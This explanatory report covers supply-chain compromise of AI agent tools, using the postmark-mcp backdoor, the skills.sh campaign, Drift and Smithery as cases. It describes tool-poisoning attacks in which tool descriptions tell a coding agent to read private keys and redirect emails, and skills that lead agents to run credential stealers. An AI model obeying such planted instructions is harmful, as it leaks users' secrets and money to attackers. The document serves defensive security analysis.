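# How a compromised AI tool affects the applications that rely on its outputs

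## How an application comes to rely on AI tools it cannot inspect

Much of the software that companies now build around language models consists of parts that other people wrote or operate. An application may get its answers from a model in another firm's data centre, fetch customer records through a connector that a second firm hosts, and send mail with a small package that a stranger published on a public registry. These parts are upstream of the application, which means they supply it with code, access or outputs, and the application is downstream of them. If an attacker gains control of an upstream part, or its maker turns it to another purpose, the damage can reach every application downstream. The part often keeps doing its advertised job, so nobody downstream has an obvious reason to inspect it.

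Agents are the applications most exposed to this. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds to this definition that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans sequences of actions towards a goal. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named tool with given arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then chooses its next step.

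Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol, and it can run on the user's machine or someone else's. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, explains that the common interface saves them much of that work but leaves decisions about permission and execution to the systems on either side. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) puts the number of active servers in early 2026 at more than 10,000 and the number of registered tools at more than 177,000. It also cites a measurement by Stein, who found that the share of tools able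 to change something in the outside world, rather than only read it, grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone in a firm's accounts office asks an assistant to find a customer's overdue invoices and send a reminder. The assistant has an email tool, which the firm installed as an MCP server on its own machine. It also has a data connector, an MCP server that another company hosts and that can read the firm's accounting system. The assistant reaches its model through a router (also called a relay, gateway or proxy), a service that forwards requests to a model provider and returns the answers. Developers use routers to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

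1. The assistant sends the request to the router, along with a description of each tool. The authors of the tools wrote those descriptions in free text, and the model picks tools by reading them, so the firm already trusts an output of each tool server. It also trusts the router with everything it sends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes why: the router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, and in between it holds the prompt, the answer and every tool input and output as plain text.
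2. The model's answer comes back through the router. It is a tool call that asks for the customer's unpaid invoices. The assistant has no way to tell the provider's exact answer from a substitute, so it trusts the router's output.
3. The assistant passes the call to the connector, which opens the accounting system with a token that the firm handed over during set-up. The firm trusts the connector's operator with that access.
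4. The connector returns three invoices, with amounts, a contact address and the bank account for payment. These go into the model's context and, through the router, back to the model. The firm trusts the connector's output.
5. The model writes a second tool call, with the text of the reminder. The email tool runs on the firm's machine and uses the firm's key to its mail service. The firm trusts the tool's code, and trusts it with the key.
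6. The email tool returns a confirmation and the model tells the user that the reminder has gone out. Unless somebody opens the mailbox, the firm trusts that output as well.

The user sees only a one-sentence request and a one-sentence answer. Every connection in between may be encrypted, which helps against eavesdroppers but not against a dishonest party at the other end of the line. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that MCP relies on transport encryption and does not itself check message integrity.

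### Code, credentials and outputs

Harm takes the code route when the consumer is harmed by running the upstream component's code. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, give the example of mcp-remote, a client package for connecting to MCP servers. A flaw in the package let a malicious server execute commands on the user's machine by supplying a crafted address during login, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. The flaw was a mistake rather than a planted back door, but the difference is small for the user, because the package ran with the user's rights and anyone who could control it had those rights too.

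An attacker can use the credential route whenever the upstream component holds or can read the consumer's keys and tokens. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and begins to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted agent's identity. Such broad access is realistic. The NSA describes a GitHub connector that users gave blanket rights over their private and public repositories. This route can harm a consumer that runs none of the supplier's code, as in the invoice example, where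 the connector runs entirely in someone else's data centre.

On the output route, harm reaches the consumer because the consumer acts on what the upstream component returns. Suppose the connector returns the three invoices with the wrong bank account number but everything else correct. The model copies the account number into the reminder, the email tool sends it, and the customer pays a thief, even though the firm ran no hostile code and leaked no keys.

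A single component can open more than one route. The email tool opens all three, because the firm runs its code, gives it a key and trusts its confirmations. The consequences depend heavily on what the agent can do. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that a coding agent's tool calls run with the developer's authority. An altered output may therefore become a shell command a moment later, which makes the output route very similar to the code route.

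### Why an altered output passes for a good one

A shop that takes exchange rates from a bad feed will misprice its goods, whether or not it uses a language model. In a conventional program, a programmer has decided in advance the one thing the program does with the rate. In an agent, the model reads a tool's result in the same context as the user's request and uses both to decide what to do next, and it can call any available tool to do it. Shen and colleagues call this a "semantic attack surface", meaning that anyone who can change any text the model reads can change the agent's behaviour without touching executable code.

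The altered text may be an instruction. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the agent to disclose the user's WhatsApp messages without the user's knowledge or approval. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one only after its second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

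The altered text may instead be false, like the account number on the invoice. This is probably the harder case, because a filter can search for text that resembles a command but can't recognise a false account number that has the right number of digits. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) makes the same point about routers: defences that screen traffic for anomalies, without authenticating where a response came from, let through any rewrite that keeps to the expected format.

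The application also lacks a correct answer to compare the output with, usually because it called the tool to get one. If it repeats the request and gets a different answer, that is only weak evidence of tampering because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, agents may act differently on identical prompts. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe human approval as the main defence against agentic risks, and often the only one. But in the invoice example, the approver would see a polite reminder with a plausible account number.

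The NSA advises developers to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component. This advice is sound, but nobody can follow it to the letter, because tools are only useful if the agent acts on some of what they return. Developers therefore choose which outputs to check against a separate source.

### How the published taxonomies divide the threats

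Researchers and industry groups have drawn up several lists of what can go wrong with MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) separates new threats from older ones that AI amplifies. Gaire and colleagues separate attacks from unintentional failures, such as a model misreading a tool's purpose, but concede that one readily leads to the other. Shen and colleagues list 38 threats in five categories, including only those for which they found a documented attack in a laboratory or in the field. Acharya and Gupta count 23 attack vectors in seven categories. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the party that must stop them, across six layers that run from the model provider to the registries where people publish tools.

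The code, credential and output routes cut across all of these. Shen and colleagues, for instance, put impersonated servers, tools that change after approval and compromised dependencies in one category because similar countermeasures (signed tool descriptions, packages identified by their content) apply to them. They explain the grouping by noting that MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so trust rests on its web address or location on disk.

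For someone worried about a compromised supplier, the lists are most useful for showing gaps in coverage. Acharya and Gupta compared three benchmarks of MCP attacks and found that none tests a supply-chain compromise or the takeover of an abandoned dependency. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped existing defences onto their six layers and found them concentrated on the tools themselves, with gaps at the host application, the transport and the supply chain. Chu sorted 116 papers by architectural layer and by how long an attack takes to unfold, and found no published defence at the ecosystem layer against attacks that build up over several sessions. None of these surveys found the supply chain well covered, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they draw on much the same young literature and Chu coded the papers alone.

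### The supplier's suppliers

The firm with the invoices may well have looked into the company that hosts its connector, but it is much less likely to have asked whose libraries that company installs. In the UK government's cyber breaches survey, 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% looked at the wider supply chain, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*. Among large businesses, 48% had reviewed their immediate suppliers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The survey covers suppliers in general, not AI tools specifically, but there is little reason to expect firms to examine a free package from a registry more closely than a supplier they pay.

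A transitive dependency is a component that an application uses only because something else it uses needs it. The best measurements for AI tools concern skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The instructions may include using other skills, installing software or contacting a service. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced such dependencies through 1.43 million public skills. Of these, 36.6% depended directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service, yet only 1.4% had a metadata field that could declare a dependency. The rest of the evidence was scattered through prose and scripts. The team recovered it with an analyser that scored 0.95 on a hand-labelled sample, where 1 means no misses and no false finds.

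A skill can depend on far more software than it declares. One skill, which designs web pages in the style of Windows 95, names three other skills and no packages, but through those three it brings in 1,754 packages. Jia and colleagues counted package exposures on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, and found that more than 70% came through a reused skill rather than the skill's own declarations. Reading only a skill's own document therefore misses many of its dependencies. They also found 194 skills from which an agent could reach a publicly reported malicious skill, 26 of them only through a dependency. Between 60% and 78% of suspicious text patterns, such as commands that download and run remote code, arrived only through dependencies, though a matching pattern justifies a closer look and does not prove malice.

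A firm's vetting of a tool can also go out of date. The NSA observes that an MCP server can often change its capabilities or its access to data after a user has approved it, without any new approval and often without the user's knowledge. The firm therefore relies on its supplier as it is today, though it examined that supplier months ago, and it relies on the supplier's own suppliers without having examined them. Trust is transitive in practice, because an attacker who takes over a file-handling library four steps away gets whatever access the chain passes along, even though nobody at the firm decided to trust that library's author.

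### The arithmetic of a shared tool

If 1,000 applications each use a separate tool, and each tool has an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised, the expected number of applications affected in a year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and the number falls between 4 and 16 in roughly 96% of years. The probability of a year with no victims is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The ten or so incidents happen at different times and involve different tools, and each is manageable to clean up.

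If all 1,000 applications instead share one tool, with the same 1% chance of being compromised each year, the expected number of victims per year is still 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no victims, and in the remaining year there are 1,000.

| Arrangement | Expected number hit per year | What a year looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate tools | 10 | Between 4 and 16 hit in about 96% of years |
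| One shared tool | 10 | None hit in 99% of years, all 1,000 in 1% |
| 1,000 separate tools, half of whose risk lies in one common library | About 10 | About 5 hit in 99.5% of years, all 1,000 in 0.5% |

The difference does not show up in averages or in experience. A firm using the shared tool had a 90% chance of going ten years without trouble, so a firm with that record can learn very little from it about its exposure.

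The 1% chance of compromise, held fixed so far, can rise when applications share a tool, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose breaking into a tool costs an attacker C and each application behind it yields V. With separate tools, the attack pays only if V is greater than C. With one shared tool, it pays if 1,000 × V is greater than C, so applications that are not worth attacking individually can become worth attacking together. The larger return also justifies putting more time and skill into the attempt, which raises the chance of success. If that chance reaches 3%, the expected number of victims is 30. Routers attract attackers for the same reason, and *Rewriting the Response Path* cites studies that identify them as concentrated points of risk.

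A popular tool attracts reviewers as well as attackers, while niche MCP servers get minimal security scrutiny, as Acharya and Gupta report from Stein's data. Sharing a tool lowers the expected harm whenever that tool is safer than the average of the tools it replaces. If its yearly chance of compromise were 0.2%, the expected number of victims would fall from 10 to 2 a year, but all 1,000 applications would fail together in one year out of 500 on average. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse 1,000 simultaneous failures are than 1,000 failures spread over a century. They may be much worse for a service that hospitals or banks depend on.

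The weakest assumption in the first row of the table is that tools are compromised independently. A thousand tools with different names may all contain the same library, and the third row shows the result if half of each tool's 1% risk comes from that library. A firm that only counted its suppliers would conclude that the first row applied. The data of Jia and colleagues suggest that many skills belong in the third. The npm package rimraf is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it through skills they reuse. On a scale from 0 (dependence spread evenly) to 1 (everything depends on one target), reuse scored 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, against 0.87 for npm, which already had a reputation for concentration. Even tools that share no code can be compromised together, because MCP standardises how they work. Gaire and colleagues point out that an attacker can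 replicate one successful exploit pattern across many implementations.

A single application's risk also grows with the number of packages it relies on. If a skill brings in 1,754 packages and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 16%. This again assumes that compromises are independent, and that a compromise in any package would reach the skill, which will not always happen.

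### What a consumer can check

A hash is a short value that a standard calculation derives from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same file. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or hash. A digital signature ties a file or message to a private key. Only the holder of that key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it and detect later changes to the file or message. Provenance is a record of where an artifact or output came from and how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, a build or a running system that others can verify. For example, a build service can attest to which source code went into a package.

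All of these checks concern identity and origin, so bad code can still pass them. A maker who turns malicious can sign the malicious version with the usual key. The checks also require the consumer to have something to check. The firm can compute the hash of the email package on its own disk, but not the hash of the connector, whose code stays on the host's machines and may change between calls. For model answers, *Rewriting the Response Path* proposes that the provider sign each response, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running.

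## postmark-mcp: a working email tool that began copying every message

Postmark is a commercial service that sends email for other companies' software. Its MCP server, whose code is on the code-sharing site GitHub, lets an AI assistant send messages and use email templates. In September 2025 Postmark had not yet published the server on npm, so the name "postmark-mcp" was available there. On 15 September a developer with the account name phanpak uploaded a working copy of Postmark's code under that name. From version 1.0.16, released two days later, one extra line of code made the tool send a blind copy of outgoing emails to the developer's own address.

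The security company Koi, whose monitoring software flagged the new version, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept sending and copying email.

### Two days of good behaviour

Most accounts imply that the developer waited longer than the dates allow. Koi describes 15 flawless versions and a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Postmark also says the impostor built trust over 15 versions. According to BeyondMachines, the developer added the harmful line of code only after the tool had won the trust of a significant user base.

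Neither Koi nor Postmark gives a release date for any version. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) does: version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18, the last, on 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The package itself is gone, but OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the harm began with 1.0.16. So the clean versions were public for about two days, and the developer released a new one roughly every three hours. (Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make 16, so either Koi miscounted or the developer skipped a number.)

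The fifteen versions of postmark-mcp don't amount to a track record. The package was gone by 25 September, so harmful versions were available for about eight days and clean ones for two. Unless downloads were heavily concentrated at the start, most people who installed it got the harmful code straight away. Koi's warning that trusted tools can turn malicious is sound, but postmark-mcp is a weak example because its users more likely trusted the name. The author credit inside the code was also borrowed, naming the Postmark employee who, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, created the genuine project.

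### How many emails

The one figure that anybody counted is the number of downloads, 1,643 in total. The much larger figures in the press come from an estimate that Koi itself calls a "guestimate". It runs as follows:

- 1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations
- 300 organisations × 10 emails a day = 3,000 emails a day
- 300 organisations × 50 emails a day = 15,000 emails a day

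None of these inputs is reliable. npm counts every download of a package, including those by mirror sites, security scanners and build servers that repeatedly reinstall it, and a developer who releases a version every three hours probably attracts more of this automatic traffic than most. Some of the downloads were of clean versions. Koi gives no source for the 20% and introduces it with "maybe". It also treats each active download as a separate organisation, though one firm can account for dozens. The number of emails per day is another guess, and the fivefold range in the result reflects only that guess, not the uncertainty in the other inputs. If 2% of the weekly downloads were working installations instead of 20%, the result would be 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

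Infosecurity Magazine repeated the estimate of 300 organisations but reported the 1,500 weekly downloads as 15,000 users. At the 20% rate used in the estimate, 15,000 users would give 3,000 organisations.

In the code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk printed, the line that copies messages is in the tool for sending ordinary email. The separate tool for sending from templates made no copy, so "every email" is slightly too strong. Neither Koi nor Snyk reports a confirmed victim. Still, a few stolen messages could do a lot of damage, because automated mail often contains password-reset links and access tokens that a thief can use to get into systems that never used postmark-mcp.

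### Why the agent had nothing to notice

Suppose the assistant in the accounts office had used postmark-mcp to send its reminder. The model writes a tool call with a recipient, a subject and a body. The tool has no field for a blind copy, so the model's call doesn't specify one either way. The server on the firm's machine then turns the call into a request to Postmark and adds the extra recipient. Postmark receives a properly authorised request and delivers two messages. The server returns an accurate confirmation with the message number, the recipient and the subject.

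Snyk compared version 1.0.18 with the clean 1.0.15 and found that the added line was the only notable difference in the code. The tool's name, field descriptions and confirmation message were unchanged, so the model read the same text as before. A more capable model would not have noticed the change, and neither would a human approving each call, who would see the same recipient and message. The customer could not have noticed either, because a blind copy is hidden from the other recipients.

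The developer also didn't need to steal the firm's key, because the package already used it to send email through Postmark. Postmark's servers then sent the copies to the developer, so the firm's firewall would have registered only ordinary traffic to Postmark. Snyk's advice to block the developer's domain at the edge of the network is therefore less useful than it looks. Searching the email logs for that domain, which Snyk also suggested, would have revealed the copies.

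### Tool descriptions that give orders

The harm in postmark-mcp came from code that the model never read. Five months earlier, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had shown that an attacker could do similar harm by putting instructions to the model in a tool's description. Invariant, which builds security tools for agents, called this technique tool poisoning. The model gets the full description, but the user typically sees only a shortened version or the tool's name, and so may not notice the instructions.

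Invariant tried this on Cursor, a popular coding agent, with a tool that only added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read two files, the user's private login key and the settings for other MCP servers (which often include passwords), and to pass their contents as an extra argument. Cursor did so after asking the user for confirmation, but the dialog did not show the full argument, so the user could not see the key.

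A second experiment more closely resembles the Postmark case. Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with the adding tool. Invariant wrote in the adding tool's description that all emails had to go to a different address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Cursor did not have to call the adding tool for this to happen. Because the email tool was genuine and unmodified, a firm could not have prevented the attack by checking every line of its email package.

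Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for a tool description that changes after approval, as in the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA recounts. When Invariant published that demonstration, it noted that some clients showed users the description when they first connected a server but did not notify them when it changed.

### What a stored hash would catch

Invariant proposes pinning the tool's description. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description, then checks the description against that hash on later connections. If the hash has changed, the client can block the tool or ask the user to approve it again. Ten days after the warning, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced an open-source scanner that includes this check.

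The check works against rug pulls, but only against those in which the description itself changes. A hash of the installed package covers different ground:

| What happens after approval | Does the description's hash change? | Does the package's hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends a new description | Yes | Only if the description is stored in the package |
| The code changes and the description does not, as in postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | No | Yes |
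| A hosted server starts to return different results | No | The user has no package to hash |
| Nothing, because the tool was already harmful | No | No |

Version 1.0.16 would have passed the description check. The send tool had no description, only short notes on each field, so a client that hashed the description alone would have hashed an empty string. A client should hash the field notes too in any case, since the model also reads them.

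A firm that had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code. But a package's hash changes with every update, so the hash of 1.0.16 would not have shown that this update was malicious. Someone would have had to read the code changes to find the backdoor. That would have been easy here, because the line named an outside address in plain text, but few people read the changes to a tool when new versions come out every three hours. Anyone who first installed the package after 17 September and then pinned it would have pinned the version with the backdoor.

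### The skills.sh campaign

Harmless skills can also become malicious later, and the altered part may be only a page of instructions. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a lookalike name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker put a doctored setup guide in seven places in the repository. Vercel and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

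The main file of each skill described legitimate work and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Skill authors normally split files this way to keep long instructions out of the model's context until they are needed. The guide contained instructions to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and it presented the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported one. On a Mac or Unix machine, the program searched 127 places for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. Several skills contained no such command but referred the agent to another skill that did, which is the kind of inherited risk that Jia and colleagues measured.

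A hash of a skill's main file is not enough because it doesn't cover the guide. A hash of the whole folder would have changed on 11 July. Neither hash would have covered the program on the attacker's server, which the attacker could replace at any time without changing the skill.

By August the registry displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. One user can be counted many times, because the counter records installs rather than unique users and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

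TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers waited for a solid download count before adding the harmful text. Zenity's dates only partly support this. On the day of the change, the registry showed 46,600 installs across six skills, under 3% of the later total. The skills had been clean for six days. They gained nearly all their apparent popularity over the next three weeks, while they were stealing credentials and appearing on the registry's trending list. The same attacker put two infected packages on PyPI in July, and defenders spotted each within two hours.

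A clean history evidently takes little effort to produce. TechRadar also reports that Zenity found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, which the attackers were apparently keeping for later.

### Servers that were never clean

Many attackers skip the clean period. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers disguised as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. The security firm Apiiro ran one on an isolated Windows machine. The server began a hidden task as soon as the agent started it and downloaded malware about 18 seconds later, before the agent had called any tool. Inspecting each tool call before approving it would have been too late. One part of the malware waited for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with one of the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900,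 which may not equal victims' losses.

These attackers had no clean history to point to, so they faked a popular one. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from an account farm, and a bot had made nearly all the recorded code changes. This worked well enough that one of the fakes came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried. According to The Hacker News (2026), an earlier group had done much the same for a clone of an MCP server that reads health data from Oura rings, creating fake copies of the project and fake contributors.

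A careful review before installation has a fair chance of catching a server like this, because the harmful code is already there, but it can't catch code added in a later update. People also increasingly leave the search for tools to an agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) covers a campaign with about 7,600 malicious repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. When researchers at the security firm Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, both gave the same malicious repository as their top pick. Claude Code, asked for a different skill, recommended the genuine one but gave the malicious one's installation steps in the same run. In other runs it looked more closely and refused.

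Postmark advises against using any package that claims to come from Postmark but is not listed in its documentation. This check is simpler than any scan, and it would have exposed postmark-mcp on 15 September, two days before it did any harm. The equivalent check would have exposed the Paperclip copies while they were still clean.

It fails when the harmful version comes from the real publisher's account. That seems to have happened to MemOS, a memory system for AI agents with about 11,500 stars on GitHub. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that three harmful versions of the MemOS npm plugin came from an account that had published legitimate ones before. The malware ran when the agent's gateway started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory in answer to a prompt. The plugin exposed users' prompts as well as their credentials.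 The security firm Socket suspected a stolen account because the harmful releases lacked the source-code reference that the project's usual build process records.

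## Drift, Smithery and Mittwald: one service that holds many customers' keys

The firms that installed postmark-mcp could have read its code on their own disks, but customers of a hosted connector have no copy to read. They give the operator permission to access their accounts on other services, and the operator stores these permissions for all its customers. An intruder who steals them can act as many customers at once. This happened at Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, and at the German web host Mittwald. Security researchers showed that it could have happened at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers.

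### Why a connector stores a token for each customer

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one online service act for a user at another without receiving the user's password. Suppose the firm with the overdue invoices connects its accounting system to a hosted connector. The connector sends an employee to the accounting system's login page. The employee logs in, sees the permissions the connector requests (the scope, such as reading invoices) and approves them. The accounting system then issues an access token, a string of characters that the connector attaches to each later request. Most OAuth tokens are "bearer" tokens, which anyone with a copy can use.

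Access tokens usually expire, often within hours. The accounting system can also issue a refresh token, which the connector exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so the employee doesn't have to log in again. A refresh token may work for months, or until somebody cancels it, which makes it more valuable to a thief than an access token. The exchange normally also requires a secret that belongs to the connector, but a thief inside the connector's systems may find that too.

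The connector needs a separate token for each customer because each approval covers only that customer's data. It has to store the tokens because it works when no employee is there to log in, such as when a chat agent talks to a website visitor at night and records the conversation in a sales database.

A careful website needs only to recognise a password, so it can store a hash instead. That wouldn't work for the connector's tokens, because it has to send the token itself and must be able to recover the original. Encrypting the stored tokens helps if someone steals a backup, but the running service must be able to decrypt them, so an intruder who controls it can too.

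### Drift: stolen tokens and searched databases

Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on company websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, deals and support requests. In August 2025 intruders used tokens stolen from Drift to copy those records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the activity from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

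Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* puts the number of compromised customers in the hundreds, while the advisory says only that the intruders exported data from "numerous" companies' Salesforce systems.

The intruders first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's database. Then they exported records, using queries that returned the details of recently active staff or up to 10,000 support cases, and searched them for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that the main purpose was to harvest such credentials. Support cases are a promising place to look because people who ask for technical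 help sometimes paste in a password or key. A token that opened only Salesforce could therefore lead to keys for other systems, and those keys still worked after Salesforce cancelled the token.

Salesloft later published an account of the break-in, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that GitHub runs). They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. Investigators found only limited reconnaissance in the environment of Salesloft's own application, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

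CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, how they reached the AWS environment, or why the tokens were there. The presence of the tokens is the least puzzling, since a connector has to keep them somewhere. It would be more useful to know whether Salesloft had encrypted them, and whether the intruders found the decryption key in the same place. The downloaded code plausibly contained a key to the AWS environment, but nothing in Salesloft's explanation confirms this.

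The campaign also affected customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce, though Salesloft at first indicated otherwise. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruders could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Google cancelled the email tokens, which had apparently kept working for days after Salesforce cancelled its own, and switched off the integration. It also advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

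### What the customers' logs recorded

Each stolen token was valid, and Salesforce recorded the intruders' queries under the user account that Drift normally used. A customer who checked only which account had accessed the database would have seen Drift's.

The intruders deleted their query jobs, the entries that Salesforce keeps for large exports, but this did not affect the underlying logs. Customers could still search those logs for the queries, the network addresses they came from and the program name sent with each request. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses, 18 of which are exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They also list four program names. "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" is conspicuous, but two of the others are the default names of common Python libraries, which a customer's own scripts may well use.

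The logs did not cover the theft of the tokens, because it happened in Drift's systems. They also did not cover what the intruders did with the exported data, so a customer had to check the logs of the system a password opened to find out whether someone had used that password from a support case. The advisory also told customers to ask Salesforce for the exact queries, which suggests that many could not reconstruct them on their own.

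The intruders stole data, and none of these accounts reports that they altered the answers of Drift's chat agent. They did not need the agent, because the tokens worked directly with Salesforce. Customers had issued the tokens so that an AI agent could do its work, but the theft would have worked the same way at any other service that held such tokens.

### Smithery: one token for more than 3,000 servers

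Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also runs servers for the people who write them. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, found a flaw in how Smithery built those servers.

An author submits a code repository, and Smithery's build machine packages the code. A configuration file in the repository names the folder to copy into the package. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the author's project. The researchers submitted a test server whose configuration named a folder outside the project. Their build instructions then sent them the folder's contents, which came from the home directory of the build machine's user account. One file held a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery hosted the servers.

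The build machine needed this token to store finished packages. Fly.io uses the same kind of credential for storing packages and for controlling running machines, and the privileges attached to a credential determine which of these it allows. Smithery's token allowed both. The researchers could use it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and the rest parts of Smithery's own service. They could also run commands with full administrator rights, which they confirmed on one server with a command that only displayed their rights. A narrower token would not have let them take over running servers directly, although an attacker might still have tried to tamper with the stored packages.

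The researchers then recorded the network traffic arriving at one server and found a client's API key for Brave, a search service. An API key is a fixed string that identifies a customer to a service. GitGuardian concludes that an attacker could have done the same on every hosted server and collected potentially thousands of customers' secrets for hundreds of services. The number of customers is an estimate because the researchers counted applications, not their users.

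An attacker who controlled Smithery's servers could also have changed what they returned to customers. The attacker could have inserted instructions for a customer's model, which GitGuardian says might have led the model to disclose sensitive information or run commands on the customer's machine. The attacker could also have returned false data, such as an invoice with the wrong account number. The stolen Drift tokens, by contrast, gave access only to data at other services.

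A customer would have had little chance of noticing. The server would have kept its web address and encryption certificate, and the customer had no code to hash, as with any hosted server. An attacker could also have changed the answers for only one customer, so asking other users whether they had seen a problem might not have helped.

Smithery fixed the flaw five days after its discovery, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then. GitGuardian does not say what anyone checked, and an intruder who only records traffic may leave few traces. Smithery replaced its own token during the repair, but this could not cancel customers' API keys. If someone had copied those keys, each would have kept working until its owner replaced it.

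### Mittwald: a connector with the customer's full rights

Mittwald mainly serves agencies that build and run websites for clients. Its customers manage those sites in a control panel called mStudio, and Mittwald offered an MCP server that let their AI assistants do the same. On 7 November 2026 its managing director, Robert Meyer, published an incident report. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the report and Mittwald's published answers to customers' questions.

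The attacker first tested a flaw in Mittwald's MCP server on 21 October, then registered test accounts and imitated an ordinary customer over the next days. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed the attack on 4 November and switched the server off. The company counts 56 compromised customer projects.

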